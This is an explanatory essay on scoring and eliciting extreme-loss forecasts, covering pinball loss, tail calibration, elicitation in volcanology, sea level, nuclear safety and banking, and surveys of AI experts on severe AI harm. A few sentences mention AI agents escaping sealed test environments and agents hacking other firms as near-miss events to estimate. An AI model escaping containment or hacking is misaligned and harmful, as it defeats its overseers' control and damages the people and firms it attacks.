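Counting exceedances ignores how far the true value was from the stated quantile. The pinball loss, which *Forecasting Multivariate Time Series under Predictive Heterogeneity* (2026) gives in its usual form, takes the distance into account. If x is the stated quantile at level q and y is the true value, the penalty is

q × (y − x) if y is at least x

(1 − q) × (x − y) if y is below x

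For a 95th percentile, each dollar by which the loss exceeds the stated value costs 95 cents, and each dollar by which it falls short costs 5 cents. Suppose that next year's worst AI incident will cost $10 million with probability 80%, $100 million with probability 12%, $1 billion with probability 6% and $10 billion with probability 2%. The 95th percentile is $1 billion, because the probabilities add up to 92% at $100 million and 98% at $1 billion. The expected penalties, in millions of dollars, are:

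| Stated 95th percentile | From losses above it | From losses below it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 256.5 | 0 | 256.5 |
| $100 million | 239.4 | 3.6 | 243 |
| $1 billion | 171 | 45 | 216 |
| $10 billion | 0 | 486 | 486 |

The true quantile has the lowest total in this example, and the same holds in general. Raising x by one dollar adds 5 cents to the penalty if the loss turns out lower than x and subtracts 95 cents if it turns out higher. The expected change is 0.05 × F(x) − 0.95 × (1 − F(x)) = F(x) − 0.95. So raising x reduces the expected penalty until F(x) reaches 0.95, and increases it after that.

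An expert who wants a low expected penalty should therefore state the true quantile, but a real panel is scored on only a few outcomes, so the ranking can easily be wrong. Suppose one expert correctly says $1 billion and a rival says $100 million. The rival's penalty is lower by 45 in the 92% of years when the worst incident costs $100 million or less, and higher by 855 in the other 8%. On average the correct expert leads by 27, but the standard deviation of the difference is 244, so it would take about 330 years for the expected lead to reach two standard errors. After ten years, there is a 43% chance that no large incident has occurred and the rival has the better score. Using the logarithms of the losses wouldn't help, since the result depends only on how many years had a large incident. For a 99.9th percentile, a comparable error would take nearly 18,000 years to detect.

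The problem is worst when every forecaster's quantile is higher than anything in the record. Gandy, Jana and Veraart (2020), in *Scoring Predictions at Extreme Quantiles*, point out that the lowest forecast then always gets the best pinball score. If three experts put the 99.9th percentile of AI losses at $20 billion, $60 billion and $300 billion, and no recorded loss reaches $20 billion, the first expert scores best whatever the true percentile is. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Regional Net-load with Conditional Extremes and Gridded NWP* (2021), a study of electricity networks, rejects comparing forecasting systems by their pinball scores at single tail quantiles, because those scores vary too much.

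Gandy and colleagues' remedy is to test a forecasting method on a less extreme quantile with less data. In one setting, they had 7,500 observations and wanted the value with a 1 in 15,000 chance of being exceeded. The analyst could fit the method to 682 of the observations, use it to estimate the value with a 1 in 1,360 chance of being exceeded, and expect about five of the other 6,818 observations to exceed it. Relative to sample size, this quantile is as extreme as the original. In simulations, this test worked better than ordinary scoring when the fitted curve suited the different parts of the data. It can't be applied directly to expert judgment, because it requires refitting the method to part of the data and experts can't forget most of what they know.

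### Scoring only the disasters

Lerch and colleagues show that judging forecasters only on disasters favours alarmists, a problem they call the forecaster's dilemma. The practice is tempting because most years provide little information about the tail, and both newspapers and courts engage in it. In 2012, for example, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after the L'Aquila earthquake, which had killed 309 people. The Supreme Court did not acquit the scientists until 2015.

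They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise, with the noise responsible for two-thirds of the variance. A perfect forecaster knew the predictable part. An uninformed one knew only the long-run distribution of outcomes. An "extremist" knew the predictable part but added 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast. Lerch and colleagues scored them with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It takes the forecast probability F(z) that the outcome will be at most z, compares it with what happened (0 if z is below the true value, 1 otherwise), squares the difference, and adds this up over all z. Lower scores are better:

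| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, largest 5% of outcomes only | Tail-weighted CRPS, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Uninformed | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

When only the largest 5% of outcomes are scored, the extremist scores better than the perfect forecaster. A forecaster who is scored only when the loss is at least $1 billion can best exploit the test by reporting the true distribution with all losses below $1 billion removed. In the example above, that forecaster would report a 75% chance of a $1 billion loss and a 25% chance of a $10 billion loss, which makes the reported 95th percentile ten times too high.

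A reviewer who looks only at disasters will also be unfair to honest experts. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) illustrates this with a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and asks whether its demand forecast was good. Even a calibrated forecaster will seem to have forecast too low on days when demand was extremely high. The bias is greatest when outcomes are hard to predict, as losses from AI incidents surely are. In the paper's simulation, the bias disappeared when the predictable part of the outcome was large enough.

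Evaluators can safely select cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, for example by checking every question where the panel gave at least a 5% chance of a billion-dollar loss. Another solution is the tail-weighted score in the last column, which counts only differences above a threshold but does so for every case, so it penalizes false alarms. *Beyond the record* (2026) uses such a score for AI forecasts of record-breaking weather.

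The weighted score removes the incentive to exaggerate and again ranks the extremist last. But it can't make up for the missing observations, and it barely separates the perfect forecaster from the uninformed one. When Lerch and colleagues tested whether scores could distinguish a normal distribution from one with heavier tails, weighting generally gave no advantage over an ordinary score on the same data.

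### What no score can detect

Even with a larger sample, scores couldn't assess every tail property. A property of a distribution is elicitable if some score has its lowest expected value only when the forecaster states that property correctly. Quantiles are elicitable because the pinball loss is such a score. In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove that the largest possible value is not elicitable, and neither is the tail index, which describes how quickly exceedance probabilities fall as losses grow.

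Scoring the whole distribution doesn't avoid this problem. Suppose a lognormal forecast is exactly right, and one-millionth of it is replaced with a distribution that has a much heavier tail. Far enough into the tail, even this small replacement determines the exceedance probabilities, and can make them too high by a factor of a thousand or a billion. But the expected score hardly changes. Under any proper score (one that rewards an honest forecast) with finite expected values, it gets worse by at most about a millionth of the penalty for forecasting the lognormal when the heavy-tailed distribution is true. A smaller replacement can bring the wrong forecast's expected score arbitrarily close to the right one's. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) shows that using several scores at once doesn't help.

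A 99th percentile is still meaningful, and with enough data, a score can identify the right one. Brehmer and Strokorb note that high quantiles have better properties than the tail index, which is mostly a tool for estimating them. But a good average score is no reason to trust an extrapolation past the 99th percentile, because the score can't be used to verify the shape of the curve beyond that point.

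### Checking occurrence and severity

Allen and colleagues propose checking the tail directly. The analyst picks a high threshold t and checks whether outcomes exceed it as often as the forecasts implied, and whether the outcomes that exceed it are as large as the forecasts implied. These checks correspond roughly to frequency and severity.

For the first, the analyst divides the number of exceedances by the sum of the stated exceedance probabilities. If experts gave a 5% chance of a billion-dollar loss on each of 100 questions and ten such losses occurred, this occurrence ratio is 10/5, or 2, and the experts halved the real frequency. For the second, each loss y above the threshold gets a position within the forecast tail:

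z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

Suppose an expert gives a 5% chance of a loss above $1 billion and a 1% chance of one above $10 billion, and the actual loss is $10 billion. Then z is (0.99 − 0.95)/0.05, or 0.8. If the expert's tail has the right shape, values of z from many such questions should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch near 1, the expert's tail is too light.

These checks can reveal tail errors that an ordinary score misses. Allen and colleagues applied them to 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 European weather stations. Two methods corrected the same raw forecasts but assumed different curves, and their average CRPS differed by only about 1%. The method with the slightly better score used a logistic curve, and its tail was much too light. The other used a generalised extreme value curve and was far more reliable in the tail, though it too failed a severity test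 at the lowest of three thresholds. The highest threshold was around the 99.5th percentile, which left roughly 400 exceedances.

Good overall calibration thus doesn't guarantee good calibration in the tail, and improving one can harm the other. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, tested three kinds of model for British wind speeds and found that all three had miscalibrated tails. Penalizing tail miscalibration during training improved forecasts of extreme winds but worsened forecasts of ordinary winds. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) applies the same two checks to forecasts of record heat.

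The latest methods correct a forecast after it has been made. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (Shahroudi and Kull, 2026) adjusts the probability of exceeding a threshold and the shape of the tail above it separately, without changing the relative probabilities below the threshold. On eight standard datasets, this improved calibration at the threshold but worsened overall calibration and scores somewhat. Every case helps to estimate the adjustment to the exceedance probability, but only cases above the threshold help to estimate the adjustment to the tail's shape. An expert with 14 seed questions and a threshold at the 95th percentile would provide an average of 0.7 such cases.

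Pooling many panels would help a little. If the questions were independent, the 49 recent panels should produce about 29 exceedances, enough to estimate the occurrence ratio to within about 36% either way. The severity check would still fail, because the experts gave no quantile above the 95th and so never said how large an exceedance was likely to be.

### How the fitted curve sets the far tail

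If experts stop at the 95th percentile, an analyst who needs the 99.9th has to choose a curve to extrapolate with. Suppose an expert gives a median of $10 million and a 95th percentile of $1 billion for the loss from next year's worst incident. A lognormal curve through both points has σ = ln(100)/1.645 ≈ 2.80. The 99.9th percentile of a normal distribution is 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, so the 99.9th percentile loss is $10 million × e^(3.09 × 2.80), or about $57 billion.

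Another common choice is a Pareto tail, in which exceedance probabilities fall as a power of the loss. Above the 95th percentile, the chance of a loss greater than x is 0.05 × ($1 billion/x)^α, where α is the Pareto index and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Solving for the quantile at level p gives

$1 billion × (0.05/(1 − p))^(1/α)

For the 99.9th percentile, the expression in brackets is 50. An index of 1 gives $50 billion, and an index of 0.7 gives 50^1.43 times $1 billion, or $267 billion.

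The third possibility is a bounded curve, which stops at an upper limit. The classical model uses one, with a flat density between the highest stated quantile and the limit, and so have analysts of AI-enabled losses. If this expert were alone on a panel and the analyst used a dollar scale with the usual 10% overshoot, the limit would be about $1.1 billion, and no quantile could be higher. A more generous limit of $5 billion gives the first row here:

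| Curve above the 95th percentile | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | 99.99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, limit of $5 billion | $4.2 billion | $4.9 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Pareto, index 1.5 | $2.9 billion | $14 billion | $63 billion |
| Pareto, index 1 | $5.0 billion | $50 billion | $500 billion |
| Lognormal | $6.7 billion | $57 billion | $333 billion |
| Pareto, index 0.7 | $10 billion | $267 billion | $7.2 trillion |

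All five rows are consistent with everything the expert said. They differ by a factor of about three at the 99th percentile, more than 50 at the 99.9th and more than 1,400 at the 99.99th. The lognormal and the Pareto with index 1 nearly agree at the 99.9th percentile but diverge beyond it, so agreement at one point does not show that two curves have the same tail.

The mean is even more sensitive to the choice. With a Pareto index of 1 or less, it is infinite, because larger losses don't become rare quickly enough to offset their size. Real losses have some limit, but the mean and any insurance premium calculated from it then depend mostly on the limit chosen. With an index of 0.7, losses between $1 billion and $1 trillion add about $0.8 billion to the expected annual loss. If the range extends to $100 trillion, they add $3.6 billion.

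In principle, data could determine the index. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, found a way to score it despite Brehmer and Strokorb's result. They take only the largest observations, divide each by a high threshold that rises as the sample grows, and score the ratios against Pareto curves. In simulations, they tested whether the true index of 1 scored better than 1.25, 0.83 and 0.67. With 1,000 observations, it didn't reliably do so. With 100,000, it always did for one type of distribution, but for another it did so only when they used a small share of the largest values. An index of 1.25 makes the 99.9th percentile 23 times the 95th, and an index of 0.83 makes it 109 times. A thousand comparable AI losses, far more than anyone has, might not be enough to choose between them.

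### Which quantiles to ask for

An analyst who intends to go beyond the 95th percentile should ask for at least one higher quantile. If the tail is Pareto, the 95th and 99th percentiles determine its index, which is ln(5) divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the 99th to the 95th. With a 95th percentile of $1 billion, a 99th of $5 billion implies an index of 1, and a 99th of $10 billion implies 0.7. If the 95th is held fixed, the 99.9th is proportional to that ratio raised to the power 2.43, so doubling the 99th multiplies the 99.9th by more than five. Few experts could defend $10 billion against $5 billion with much confidence, which is a good reason to publish the 99.9th percentile under several curves instead of one.

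More flexible curves need more answers from the expert. Gandy and colleagues use the generalised Pareto distribution, which has separate parameters for the scale and shape of the tail and can represent a power law, an exponential decline or an upper limit. Fitting it above a known 95th percentile takes two more points. For the second, it is better to ask for the chance of a loss above a fixed amount, such as $10 billion, than for a 99.9th percentile, because people give much the same answer for a 99.9th percentile as for a 99th. The analyst can also use the answer to check the expert's consistency, since the chance of a loss above $10 billion should be about 0.5% with an index of 1 and 1% with an index of 0.7. If the analyst wants a bounded curve, the expert should also say whether any loss is too large to happen and why, so that the limit doesn't come from a software setting.

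Experts should give the same upper quantiles for the seed questions as for the target questions. Fourteen seed questions are too few to confirm that an expert's 99th percentiles are calibrated, but two true values above them would strongly suggest that they are too low. When a true value exceeds the 95th percentile, the analyst can also check whether it exceeds the 99th, which should happen one time in five if the expert is calibrated.

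## How other fields elicit rare, extreme losses

Volcanologists, glaciologists, nuclear engineers and bank managers have had to estimate extreme outcomes that their records were too short to show. Most of those outcomes haven't had time to happen, so the cases provide little evidence of whether the experts' 99th percentiles were right. They are more useful for showing which questions experts could answer and how analysts turned those answers into tail estimates.

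### A volcano on Montserrat

In 1902 a volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Martinique killed as many as 29,000 people. When a volcano on nearby Guadeloupe showed signs of unrest in 1976, the authorities evacuated people for several months, but the feared eruption never came, and the scientists quarrelled in public. *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (Aspinall, 2006) describes how this embarrassment led to a proposal to use Cooke's classical model in the next crisis. That crisis began in July 1995, when the Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat became active after 400 years.

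More than 70 scientists and technical staff worked at the volcano's observatory over nearly ten years, and nearly all took part in elicitations. The organisers hurriedly wrote seed questions on matters such as the cost of a well-known evacuation and the share of volcano deaths worldwide caused by pyroclastic flows (avalanches of hot gas and ash). The highest expert's weight was 48,000 times the lowest. Scoring the answers as if there had been only a third as many seed questions reduced the ratio to 27. It also widened the combined ranges, because more people's extreme values counted. Aspinall considers the wider ranges a conservative picture of the group's uncertainty.

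The target questions were about probabilities on an event tree, a diagram in which each event branches into possible next events. An early tree covered whether the unrest involved fresh magma, whether a dome or an explosion would come first, and whether pyroclastic flows would stay in one valley or also reach the north or west. The staff estimated its probabilities three times in about a year, and Aspinall prints them beside the actual course of the eruption. This comparison is a weak test of calibration because one eruption takes only one path through the tree.

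The tail of the death toll came from a simulation that combined the experts' probabilities, including their uncertainty, with the number of people exposed and the lethality of each hazard. It produced a curve giving the chance of N or more deaths in the next six months. The analysts redrew the curve as the volcano changed, and a 2001 version compared the risk before and after moving the boundary of the exclusion zone. AI incidents could be split in the same way, since a security specialist may have a good idea of how often an AI agent will break out of a test environment but no particular insight into what the damage would cost a hospital.

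Aspinall also reports a British dam safety study in which the choice of expert weights had little effect on the upper tail for one quantity. One combined distribution gave all 11 experts some weight, and another used only the top six. The upper ends of their 90% ranges were 22,000 and 25,000, while the lower ends, 17.5 and 50.8, differed almost threefold. This is only one quantity, but it suggests that analysts should check how much the weights affect the result before debating which weights to use.

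### Ice sheets and sea level

Coastal planners need an upper estimate for a rise in sea level that nobody will be able to measure for decades. In 2013 Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall published an elicitation of how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would add by 2100. The experts disagreed strongly, which the pooled figures alone don't reveal. Bamber, Aspinall and others later repeated the exercise for *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), this time asking about two levels of warming:

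| Elicitation | Median rise from ice sheets by 2100 | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 29 cm | 84 cm |
| 2019, 2°C of warming | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 2019, 5°C of warming | 51 cm | 178 cm |

Increasing warming from 2°C to 5°C adds 25 cm to the median but 97 cm to the 95th percentile. A survey that asked only for best guesses would have missed most of the difference that matters to someone building a sea wall. By 2200, the 95th percentile for 5°C reaches 7.5 metres, because parts of both West and East Antarctica could become unstable.

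The 2019 study also modelled how far large losses from different parts of the ice would occur together, which raised the estimates by about 15%. To see why, suppose two ice sheets each have a bell-curve forecast with a 95th percentile 30 cm above its median. The 95th percentile of their total is 42 cm above the median if the two are independent, and 60 cm above if they always rise and fall together. Anyone who elicits separate distributions for AI fraud, outages and hacking, then adds them up, must also decide how far those losses would occur together. They may be closer to rising and falling together than to being independent, since one faulty model could be behind all three.

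These panels could rely on physics, and satellite measurements will eventually show whether the early part of the forecast was too low, but the 95th percentiles remain untested. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* still puts a total sea-level rise of more than 2 metres by 2100 within the 90% range if emissions stay high, so a planner can design for 2 metres without believing it is likely.

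### Nuclear accidents in parts

Nuclear safety analysts break a disaster into steps and ask experts to estimate the probability of the steps they can't measure. If a cooling system fails once in 100 years, the backup then fails one time in 100, and the containment then leaks one time in ten, the chance of a release is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10, or one in 100,000 a year. Nobody could judge that figure from experience, but engineers can learn about the individual steps by testing pumps and studying the strength of concrete.

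Errors in the steps also multiply. If each of the three figures could be wrong by a factor of three either way, and the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about seven. If all three experts are too optimistic by a factor of three, the true risk is 27 times the estimate. The arithmetic assumes that each probability is estimated given the earlier failures, since a flood that disables the cooling may also disable the backup.

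Cooke and Goossens count 98 experts in the Delft collection's nuclear panels. They gave 20,461 distributions for 2,203 quantities, or about 209 per expert. In a joint project on accident consequences, the European Union and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission weighted their experts equally. The organisers had chosen panel members to represent different interests in equal numbers, and unequal weights would have upset that balance. A panel drawn from AI developers, their critics and insurers might need equal weights for the same reason.

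Cooke and Goossens also offer a test of whether a question suits expert judgment. Relevant theories and measurements should exist, even though nobody can measure the quantity itself. Their example is a substance's toxicity to people, which researchers don't test directly but can estimate from other species. Some steps in an AI accident would pass this test. For instance, developers can measure how often a model escapes a sealed environment, and experts can then judge how that rate would change outside it. There is no comparable experiment for the total cost of a catastrophe.

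### Banks and the one-in-a-thousand-year loss

The closest match to the AI problem is operational risk in banking, which is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. It includes fraud, lawsuits and computer failures. Barings Bank collapsed in 1995 after a rogue trader lost about £827 million. Under Basel II, a set of international banking rules, a bank could, with its supervisor's approval, use its own model to decide how much capital to hold against such losses. The capital had to cover the 99.9th percentile of the total loss in a year, which a bank should exceed in only one year in a thousand.

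No bank had enough data to estimate the 99.9th percentile of its yearly operational losses. *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* (Shevchenko and Peters, 2013) shows that if losses are lognormal with σ = 2, estimating the 99.9th percentile of a single loss to within 10% would take about 141,000 recorded losses. With 1,000 losses, the margin of error is larger than the quantile itself. The yearly total requires even more data. A bank with ten losses a year has 10,000 in a thousand years, so the 99.9th percentile of its yearly total is roughly the 99.99th percentile of a single loss. Estimating that to the same precision would take about a million losses.

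The rules therefore required banks to add the judgment of experienced managers, a practice known as scenario analysis. For the Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009), 65 banks submitted 9,687 scenarios in three forms:

| Form | What the managers estimated | Banks |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | One loss and how often it would happen | 34 |
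| Percentile | The loss at each of a few percentiles, often up to the 99th or 99.9th | 18 |
| Interval | How often losses would fall in each of several ranges | 13 |

Managers often expressed frequency as a return period, the average time between losses of at least a given size. A typical question would be "How often would you expect a fraud that costs the bank more than €20 million?", and the answer might be "once in ten years". Shevchenko and Peters found few published studies of elicitation for these models, but those few suggest that bank experts understand this kind of question well, though not necessarily that they answer it accurately.

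If a bank has λ losses a year and its managers expect one above L every d years, the chance that any single loss exceeds L is 1/(λ × d). If a bank has ten losses a year and its managers expect one above €20 million every 10 years and one above €100 million every 100 years, those amounts are the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of a single loss. A lognormal curve through both puts the one-in-1,000-year loss at about €380 million. Raising the second answer by half, to €150 million, would more than double that estimate, to about €790 million.

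At the typical bank, the scenarios implied a loss above €88 million once in 100 years and above €194 million once in 1,000 years, so a loss ten times as rare was only 2.2 times as large. The banks' records suggest a longer tail, because the 20 largest of their 10.6 million losses made up 29.5% of the total cost. The comparison is loose because the records combine banks of very different sizes, the two scenario figures are medians across banks, and a list of individual scenarios can't produce a loss larger than the worst one on it. Still, the small increase resembles the answers of the business students who gave nearly the same value for the 99th and 99.9th percentiles.

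For smaller losses, the scenario estimates were closer to the records. Among losses above €1 million, the typical bank's 95th percentile was €19.0 million in the scenarios and €14.1 million in the records. At banks that used their own models, the scenarios implied 640 such losses a year for every trillion euros of gross income, compared with 816 in the records. At other banks, the scenarios implied 993 and the records 288. The typical bank had no recorded losses above €10 million to compare with its scenarios. Most of the records also stopped at the end of 2007 or in March 2008, before the worst of the financial crisis.

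The good agreement at banks with their own models is less impressive than it looks, because the managers may simply have repeated figures from their banks' loss records. According to the Basel Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2009), 38 of 42 such banks used their own loss records as an input to the scenarios.

The same survey found weak protection against bias. Most of the banks held workshops, but only 17 of the 42 explicitly dealt with overconfidence and only 11 with anchoring, although the Committee noted that anchoring makes estimates of the 99.9th percentile too low. Fourteen dealt with motivational bias, where people skew an estimate because they have a stake in the result. Managers had a motive to estimate low, because smaller estimated losses could mean holding less capital. Banks with their own models typically held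 less capital, at 10.8% of gross income against 12.8% elsewhere, but the rules had offered lower capital as a reward for better risk management, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone skewed the estimates. AI developers who estimate the risk of their own models have a similar motive, and a panel with no stake in the result would be a useful check on them.

### Why regulators gave up the banks' models

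In March 2016 the Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* proposed abolishing the models that banks had built to calculate their capital for operational risk. The Committee said that the models were inherently complex, and that banks built them so differently that nobody could compare the results, which had eroded confidence in the capital figures. According to ORX, an association through which banks share loss data, the Committee published the final rules in December 2017. The rules replaced the models with a standard formula based on a bank's accounts and, where national regulators choose to include them, its past losses.

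The Committee did not blame the managers' judgments for the divergence, and their effect cannot be cleanly separated from that of the models. The models alone could have caused much of the divergence, because banks chose very different curves for the severity of losses, and curves that agree at the 95th percentile can be far apart at the 99.9th. But banks also handled the judgments inconsistently, with the typical Japanese bank using 673 scenarios and the typical North American bank 71. Dutta and Babbel (2010), in *Scenario Analysis in the Measurement of Operational Risk Capital*, called the use of scenarios in these calculations "arbitrary and often inaccurate", and proposed a way to measure how much each scenario changed a bank's capital.

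The required percentile was probably a bigger problem than either. If managers everywhere had been equally overconfident, every bank's capital would have been too low, but the banks would not have disagreed so much. They disagreed because the rules required a figure for which there was almost no evidence, so each bank relied on its own assumptions. Regulators seem to have recognized this. Before proposing abolition, they had suggested lowering the confidence level and making better use of scenarios, according to *Basel Committee to consult on scrapping op risk modelling*, an article from the trade publication Risk.net.

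Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016), in *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach*, tested the formula proposed to replace the models and found that it didn't respond properly when a bank's risk changed. ORX (2024) reported that many banks saw an opportunity to adapt their old models to day-to-day risk management, using the parts of the loss distribution more relevant to it. So the models may have been useful for ordinary bad years, even though they failed as a way to set capital for the worst year in a thousand.

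### Asking for a one-in-ten-year loss

AI specialists have less evidence to work from than any of these experts. Soufrière Hills became one of the most closely monitored volcanoes in the world, and its steam explosions gave warning before the lethal flows began. Ice will melt in 2100 by the same physics as today. Banks had few large losses but millions of small ones. AI incident databases gain a few hundred cases a year, which careful readers rate inconsistently, and the systems involved may be obsolete within a year or two. The events closest to near-misses, such as the OpenAI and Anthropic agents hacking other firms, could help experts judge the early steps of an accident if the developers published enough detail.

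An analyst can partly compensate by asking about a less extreme loss, for example, "What is the largest loss from a single AI incident that you would expect the world to see once in ten years?" Experts can compare a loss of that size with events they remember. If such losses arrive at a steady average rate, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%, so the answer is close to the 90th percentile of the loss from the year's worst incident. The answer is also easier to check, because if it is right, there is a 63% chance of seeing a loss that large within ten years. For a one-in-1,000-year loss the chance is 1%, so ten years without one would be almost no evidence about whether the estimate was right.

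Analysts can check estimates about single firms sooner. Suppose 100 firms each name the AI loss they expect to exceed once in ten years. If their estimates are well calibrated, about ten firms should exceed their figure in the first year. The count could be two or 20 by chance if the firms all rely on the same AI model, so analysts would need several years of counts to judge the estimates.

Return periods suit AI less well than volcanoes because "once in ten years" implies that the next ten years will be much alike. An expert who expects far more capable systems by 2030 can't tell which year's systems to consider. The volcanologists on Montserrat avoided this problem by forecasting six months at a time and then updating. For AI, an analyst could ask a panel, "Imagine ten versions of next year. What loss would the worst incident exceed in only one of them?" To test whether the wording changes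 the answers, the analyst could ask half the panel this question and the other half the ordinary return-period question.

An insurer who needs the one-in-1,000-year loss would still have to extrapolate from the experts' answers. The insurer could publish the experts' one-in-ten-year figure separately from the assumption about the tail, so that a reader who distrusts the assumption can replace it.

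## Surveys of AI experts about severe harm

Two large surveys reported in 2026 come closest to a public elicitation of expert estimates of severe AI harm. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer a few forecasting questions about once a month. An MIT-led team ran a Delphi study in which 272 experts spread points over five levels of harm. Neither survey asked for a 95th percentile of harm, so anyone who wants one has to work out how much can be inferred about the tail from the answers.

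### What "the median expert" means

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes a panel of 339 computer scientists, economists, AI industry employees and policy researchers. Sixty "superforecasters", people who forecast accurately in earlier tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Experts earn about $167 per survey, with extra prizes for accuracy. When forecasting an uncertain quantity, they usually give 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles.

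One question asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median answer was 18%, and the report gives three different ranges around it:

| Range | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Middle half of the experts' medians | 9% | 30% |
| Median of the 25th percentiles and median of the 75th percentiles | 9% | 28% |
| 25th and 75th percentiles of the pooled distribution | 7.3% | 34.6% |

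The spread of the experts' medians measures how much they disagree. If every expert had answered 10%, 18% and 40%, the medians would have no spread, even though each expert was very unsure. The medians of the quartiles show how unsure a typical expert is, but not how much experts disagree. The pooled distribution is a linear pool of curves fitted to each expert's answers, so it includes both disagreement and individual uncertainty. Across all the questions of this kind, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the pooled variance, and individual experts' uncertainty for 49%.

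The report's statement that the median expert gives a 25% chance of a share above 28% means that 28% is the median of the experts' 75th percentiles. Medians taken at each percentile may not together match any one expert's beliefs, because the expert in the middle on one percentile may not be in the middle on another. Taking medians, like averaging quantiles, also ignores how far apart the experts are. Pooling raised the 75th percentile from 28% to 34.6%, and the difference would probably be larger at the 95th.

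Nobody can check that from the answers, because the experts gave no percentiles above the 75th. Murphy and colleagues warn that the pooled distribution depends on an assumed curve, especially in the tails. Extrapolating to the tails in this way had already failed with Alpert and Raiffa's students.

### Harm forecasts from May and June 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of the panel's ninth survey (Wave 9). The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the public said 35%. Assuming such an event happens, the experts put the 25th percentile of its date at 2031 and the median at 2035.

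These quantiles measure how soon a loss might pass the threshold, but not how far past it the loss might go. The threshold also combines deaths and financial damage. An AI error that killed 60 people would count even if it cost only $10 million, and so would a $100 billion outage that killed nobody. Since 50 deaths are much more likely than $100 billion in damage, the 62% probably reflects deaths more than money, and an insurer can learn little from it about the largest losses.

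The experts also made forecasts for two scenarios. In the "slow" one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the "rapid" one, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

| Median expert's forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
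| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| The same, 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| The same, 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The experts' 75th percentile for cybercrime losses in 2031 under rapid progress was $93 billion. This is the closest Wave 9 comes to a tail quantile of harm, although it covers all cybercrime reported to the FBI, whether or not AI played a part. The figure also looks modest given that reported losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. If losses kept doubling every three years, they would reach about $84 billion in 2031, well above the median forecast for rapid progress and not far below the 75th percentile. Growth may slow down, but the experts seem to have made little allowance for it to speed up.

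To get a 95th percentile from these answers, an analyst has to choose a curve, though it would have been better to ask the experts for that percentile directly. A lognormal with a median of $70 billion and a 75th percentile of $93 billion has a σ of 0.42, which puts the 95th percentile at about $140 billion. A Pareto tail with an index of 2 that starts at the 75th percentile puts it at $93 billion × √5, or about $208 billion.

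### An exceedance curve from five bins

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk, such as fraud, loss of privacy and AI-enabled weapons. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, the question was how likely each level was "to occur from [Risk Name] over the next 5 years".

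Experts estimated the probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 from each of 24 risks under two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks, and in "pragmatic mitigations" they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Under business as usual, the average probability was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for AI with dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and for cyberattacks and weapons (21.0%). With mitigations, the average was still above 10% for five risks and at least 5% for all 24.

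Adding up the points from the top level downwards gives an exceedance curve. The points below are invented, but they match the published figures for dangerous capabilities, which are 21.5% for catastrophic harm and an average severity of 3.49 on the scale from 1 to 5:

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Points | Chance of this level or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None | Under $10,000 | 5.5 | 100% |
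| 2. Minor | None | $10,000 to $1 million | 16 | 94.5% |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | 24 | 78.5% |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | 33 | 54.5% |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million | $100 billion and above | 21.5 | 21.5% |

The median falls in the severe level. The 95th percentile falls in the catastrophic level, as it does for all 24 risks, since each has at least 5% of its points there. For money, that level starts at $100 billion and runs past $10 trillion, so the survey can't distinguish a 95th percentile of $150 billion from one of $15 trillion for any of the risks.

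The scale also has a gap between severe and catastrophic, where a $50 billion loss would fall. The team first set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot test, because some of the risks already do more than $10 billion of damage a year.
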